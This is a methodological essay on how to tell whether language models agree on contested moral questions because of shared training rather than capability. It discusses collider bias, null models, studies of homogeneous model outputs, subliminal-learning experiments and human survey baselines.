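Adjusting for accuracy can also make training appear to affect judgments when it does not. This happens when something else affects both accuracy and judgments.

Suppose some models train on exam questions from the same supplier, which makes them more accurate but has no effect on their moral judgments. Separately, some models reason at length before they answer, which makes them both more accurate and more lenient. A large pool contains equal numbers of four kinds of model:

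| Supplier's questions | Long reasoning | Accuracy | Calls a contested act acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% | 20% of the time |
| Yes | No | 80% | 20% of the time |
| No | Yes | 80% | 80% of the time |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 80% of the time |

Across the whole pool, two models agree on 50% of contested questions whether both used the supplier or only one did. This is the right result, since the supplier's questions don't affect moral judgments.

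Now suppose a careful researcher compares only models with 80% accuracy. In that group, the models that used the supplier all answer without long reasoning, and the others all reason at length. Two models that used the supplier agree on 68% of contested questions, while a mixed pair agrees on only 32%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the supplier had shaped the models' morals.

Statisticians call accuracy a *collider* here because two separate causes affect it. Matching the models on reasoning as well would remove the false link, but researchers can match only on causes they know about, and companies keep many details of their training private.

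### Comparing finished models

One common design compares pairs of models from the same developer with pairs from different developers, at similar levels of capability. Capability is best measured on a separate knowledge test, so that the matching does not also control for moral judgments learned in training. Evidence of this kind includes Kim and colleagues' estimate that sharing a developer adds about 2 to 7 points to the rate of identical wrong answers, and the clustering of Hugging Face models by shared origin.

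This design can detect only what one company's models share beyond what the whole industry shares. If similar web text and raters across companies add 20 points to every pair's agreement, and having the same developer adds another 5, the comparison will find only the 5. A small difference could therefore mean either that shared training has little effect or that it has a large effect on all models.

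Another approach is to use only contested questions, so that models cannot agree by both being right. The baseline is then the agreement expected from how often each model gives each verdict. Two models that each answer "acceptable" 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions if their answers were unrelated. However, if human feedback taught both models to be lenient, correcting for this baseline removes an effect of training. Researchers should therefore report agreement with and without the correction.

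Researchers can also compare how often two models agree with how often each repeats its own answer. If two models agree on 80% of questions and each repeats its own answer on 82%, nearly all of their disagreement is noise. If each repeats its own answer on 98%, they really differ on many questions. This comparison measures how alike the models are without identifying the cause.

### Choices with no better answer

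Arbitrary choices can help separate shared training from capability because they have no correct answer. Suppose researchers prompt two models to call a coin toss, and each answers "heads" 90% of the time. The models agree on 82% of tosses, compared with 50% for two fair coins. Correctness can't explain the extra agreement, and neither can skill at imitating a coin, because a model with that skill would answer "heads" only half the time.

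Two models could agree on heads or tails for reasons other than similar tuning. People have favourites too, and a model that predicts human text well will learn them. The sampling settings also affect agreement. If two models each give heads a probability of 55%, they agree 50.5% of the time when their answers are drawn at random from those probabilities, but 100% of the time when they always give the most likely answer. Testing the pretrained versions as well would help. If those answer "heads" and "tails" equally often, and the finished models both favour "heads", the later stages of training must have produced the preference.

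In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests, which also have no single correct answer. They gave 25 models 100 requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity.

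The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, so answers from some pairs of models were about as similar as repeated answers from one model. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share data or have learned from other models' output, but do not establish the cause.

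These similarities also need a null model. Answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1, are a poor baseline because they differ in topic, vocabulary and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. This is the open-ended equivalent of expected agreement, because any competent writer stays on topic and uses a suitable format. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the similarity between pairs of models ranges from about this level to about 0.1 above it.

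Some similarity remains unexplained. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues found was two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. But this is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble one another.

The content of the metaphors is better evidence that the models share a favourite. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. It was a river in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. Accuracy cannot explain this agreement, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with volunteers recruited online, but suspected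 that language models had written most of the replies.

Using models from several companies does not necessarily produce more varied ideas. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports a late-stage diversity score of 0.249 for systems that mixed model families, within the range of 0.219 to 0.405 for systems that used only one family. But only three runs were mixed, and agents in the same system may influence one another.

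### Training the models on purpose

In the simplest training experiment, researchers tune each of two base models on each of two datasets, producing four models. Suppose models that share neither a base nor tuning data agree on 55% of contested questions, models that share only a base agree on 60%, and models that share only tuning data agree on 75%. Sharing a base then adds 5 points of agreement, and sharing tuning data adds 20. The two datasets should improve general test scores equally, so that capability does not account for the difference. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with other base models, since the first two might be unusually alike by chance.

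Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 and Llama before and after instruction tuning, but this is weaker evidence because they did not choose the tuning data or control its effect on capability.

*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues (2025), is the best-known evidence that a preference can pass from one model to another through training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the procedure:

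1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes says cats.

There is no correct favourite animal, and the lists contain no information about animals, so capability can't explain the result. Training on another model's output can therefore pass on a preference that a person reading the data would not notice.

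Whether subliminal learning could occur between different companies' models depends on whether it requires a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base as a condition of the original result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. OLMo named cats in 1.5% of answers before training on numbers generated by a Qwen model that favored cats, and in 1.7% afterward.

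*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from lists of numbers. The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. The student can recover it only if the same internal structures link the preference to the numbers in both models, which would require the models to start from the same weights. If that is right, training on number lists could make one company's models more alike but would do little to increase the similarity between models that competitors built from scratch.

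But the requirement is now in dispute. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the training text and its order, the size and the architecture, and reports that teacher and student did not have to share any of these. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a recent finding that ordinary language can carry a trait between architectures even if numbers usually can't. This finding is more relevant to commercial models because they learn mostly from text, some of which other models may have written.

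The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 9%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, reports that the effect does not depend on LoRA.

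A favourite animal is also very different from a moral value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that a student model that keeps mentioning owls may have acquired the teacher's liking for owls or just the concept of an owl. These experiments show that transmission through training is possible, but not how much of the agreement between commercial models comes from it.

### People as a baseline

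Another way to judge agreement on contested questions is to compare it with agreement among people. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked seven models to play 277 real philosophers, giving the models details of each philosopher's university, doctorate and specialities. The models then answered 100 questions from a survey of the profession. On a typical question, their answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times less than the real philosophers' answers.

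The models also tied opinions too closely to specialities. When GPT-5.1 played the philosophers, specialising in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with holding a biological view of personal identity. The strongest such correlation in the 2020 survey of the profession was 0.29.

These results concern one model simulating many people, not agreement between models. A model might reduce philosophers to stereotypes while its own judgments still differ considerably from another model's.

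The human data are also sparse, with about 81% of the philosophers' answers missing and roughly 53 left per question. The models' correlations were slightly weaker than the philosophers' (about 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.10) when averaged over all the links between background and opinion. With 53 answers, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.1. The evidence for excessive correlation here therefore comes from the strongest links, not the average.

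Comparisons with people also need to account for reliability. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had models play ordinary American survey respondents. In their answers, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people. The usual remedies, such as asking for more varied opinions, lowered these correlations by making the answers more random. With one model, the simulated people's consistency when asked again fell to 33–59% of the human level. Bang and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal reliability, so that random answers aren't mistaken for diverse opinions. The same precaution makes sense when comparing agreement between models with agreement between people.

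Agreement among people is an imperfect baseline for how much models without shared training would agree, because people also share languages, schools and news. The baseline would also change if researchers asked philosophers instead of the general public.

It also treats a model as comparable to one person, but one that has learned from millions of people may be more like an opinion poll. Suppose 60% of people think an act is acceptable. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, but two polls of 1,000 people each will almost always find the same majority. Models that tend to give the typical answer could therefore agree far more than people do, even if their makers tuned them quite differently.

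### What to report

A study of agreement between two models should report enough for readers to judge how much of it capability could explain:

1. Ask people the same questions, and separate the clear ones from the contested ones before looking at the models' answers.
2. Report each model's accuracy on the clear questions.
3. Report raw agreement and corrected agreement for each group, and state the null model.
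4. Ask the questions again with new wording and the options in a different order, and report how often each model repeats its answer.
5. Give an interval for each estimate of agreement.

Here is the procedure applied to two invented models from different companies, with 1,000 two-option questions. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| | 800 clear questions | 200 contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% and 92.5% | No answer key |
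| Raw agreement | 92.5% (91–94%) | 75% (69–81%) |
| Null model | Independent, given accuracy | Independent, given how often each says "acceptable" (60% and 55%) |
| Expected agreement | 88% | 51% |
| Corrected agreement | 0.36 (0.24–0.49) | 0.49 (0.37–0.61) |
| Repeats its own answer | 98% and 97% | 90% and 85% |
| Agreement corrected for noise | Not needed | 83% (75–91%) |

The 89% raw agreement over all 1,000 questions overstates the evidence for shared values, because on the clear questions accuracy alone would produce 88 of the 92.5 percentage points of agreement. The models make the same mistake 20 times, whereas we would expect 3 if their errors were independent. If answers from other companies' models showed that some questions were unusually hard, the expected number of shared mistakes might rise to 12, and the corrected score would fall from 0.36 to 0.21.

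The contested questions are more informative. Two people would agree on about half of them, while the models agree on three quarters and probably lean the same way on even more. Accuracy can't explain the extra agreement. The models may have learned the same common opinions from human writing, or they may have reached the same conclusions by reasoning.

Suppose other pairs of equally capable models from different companies agree on 74% of the contested questions. Then these two models have no special link, and whatever makes them agree affects the whole industry. The next step would be to train copies of the same base model on equally useful feedback, with each copy's feedback coming from people with different moral views. If the resulting models still leaned the same way on most contested questions, the feedback would be an unlikely cause of the agreement.
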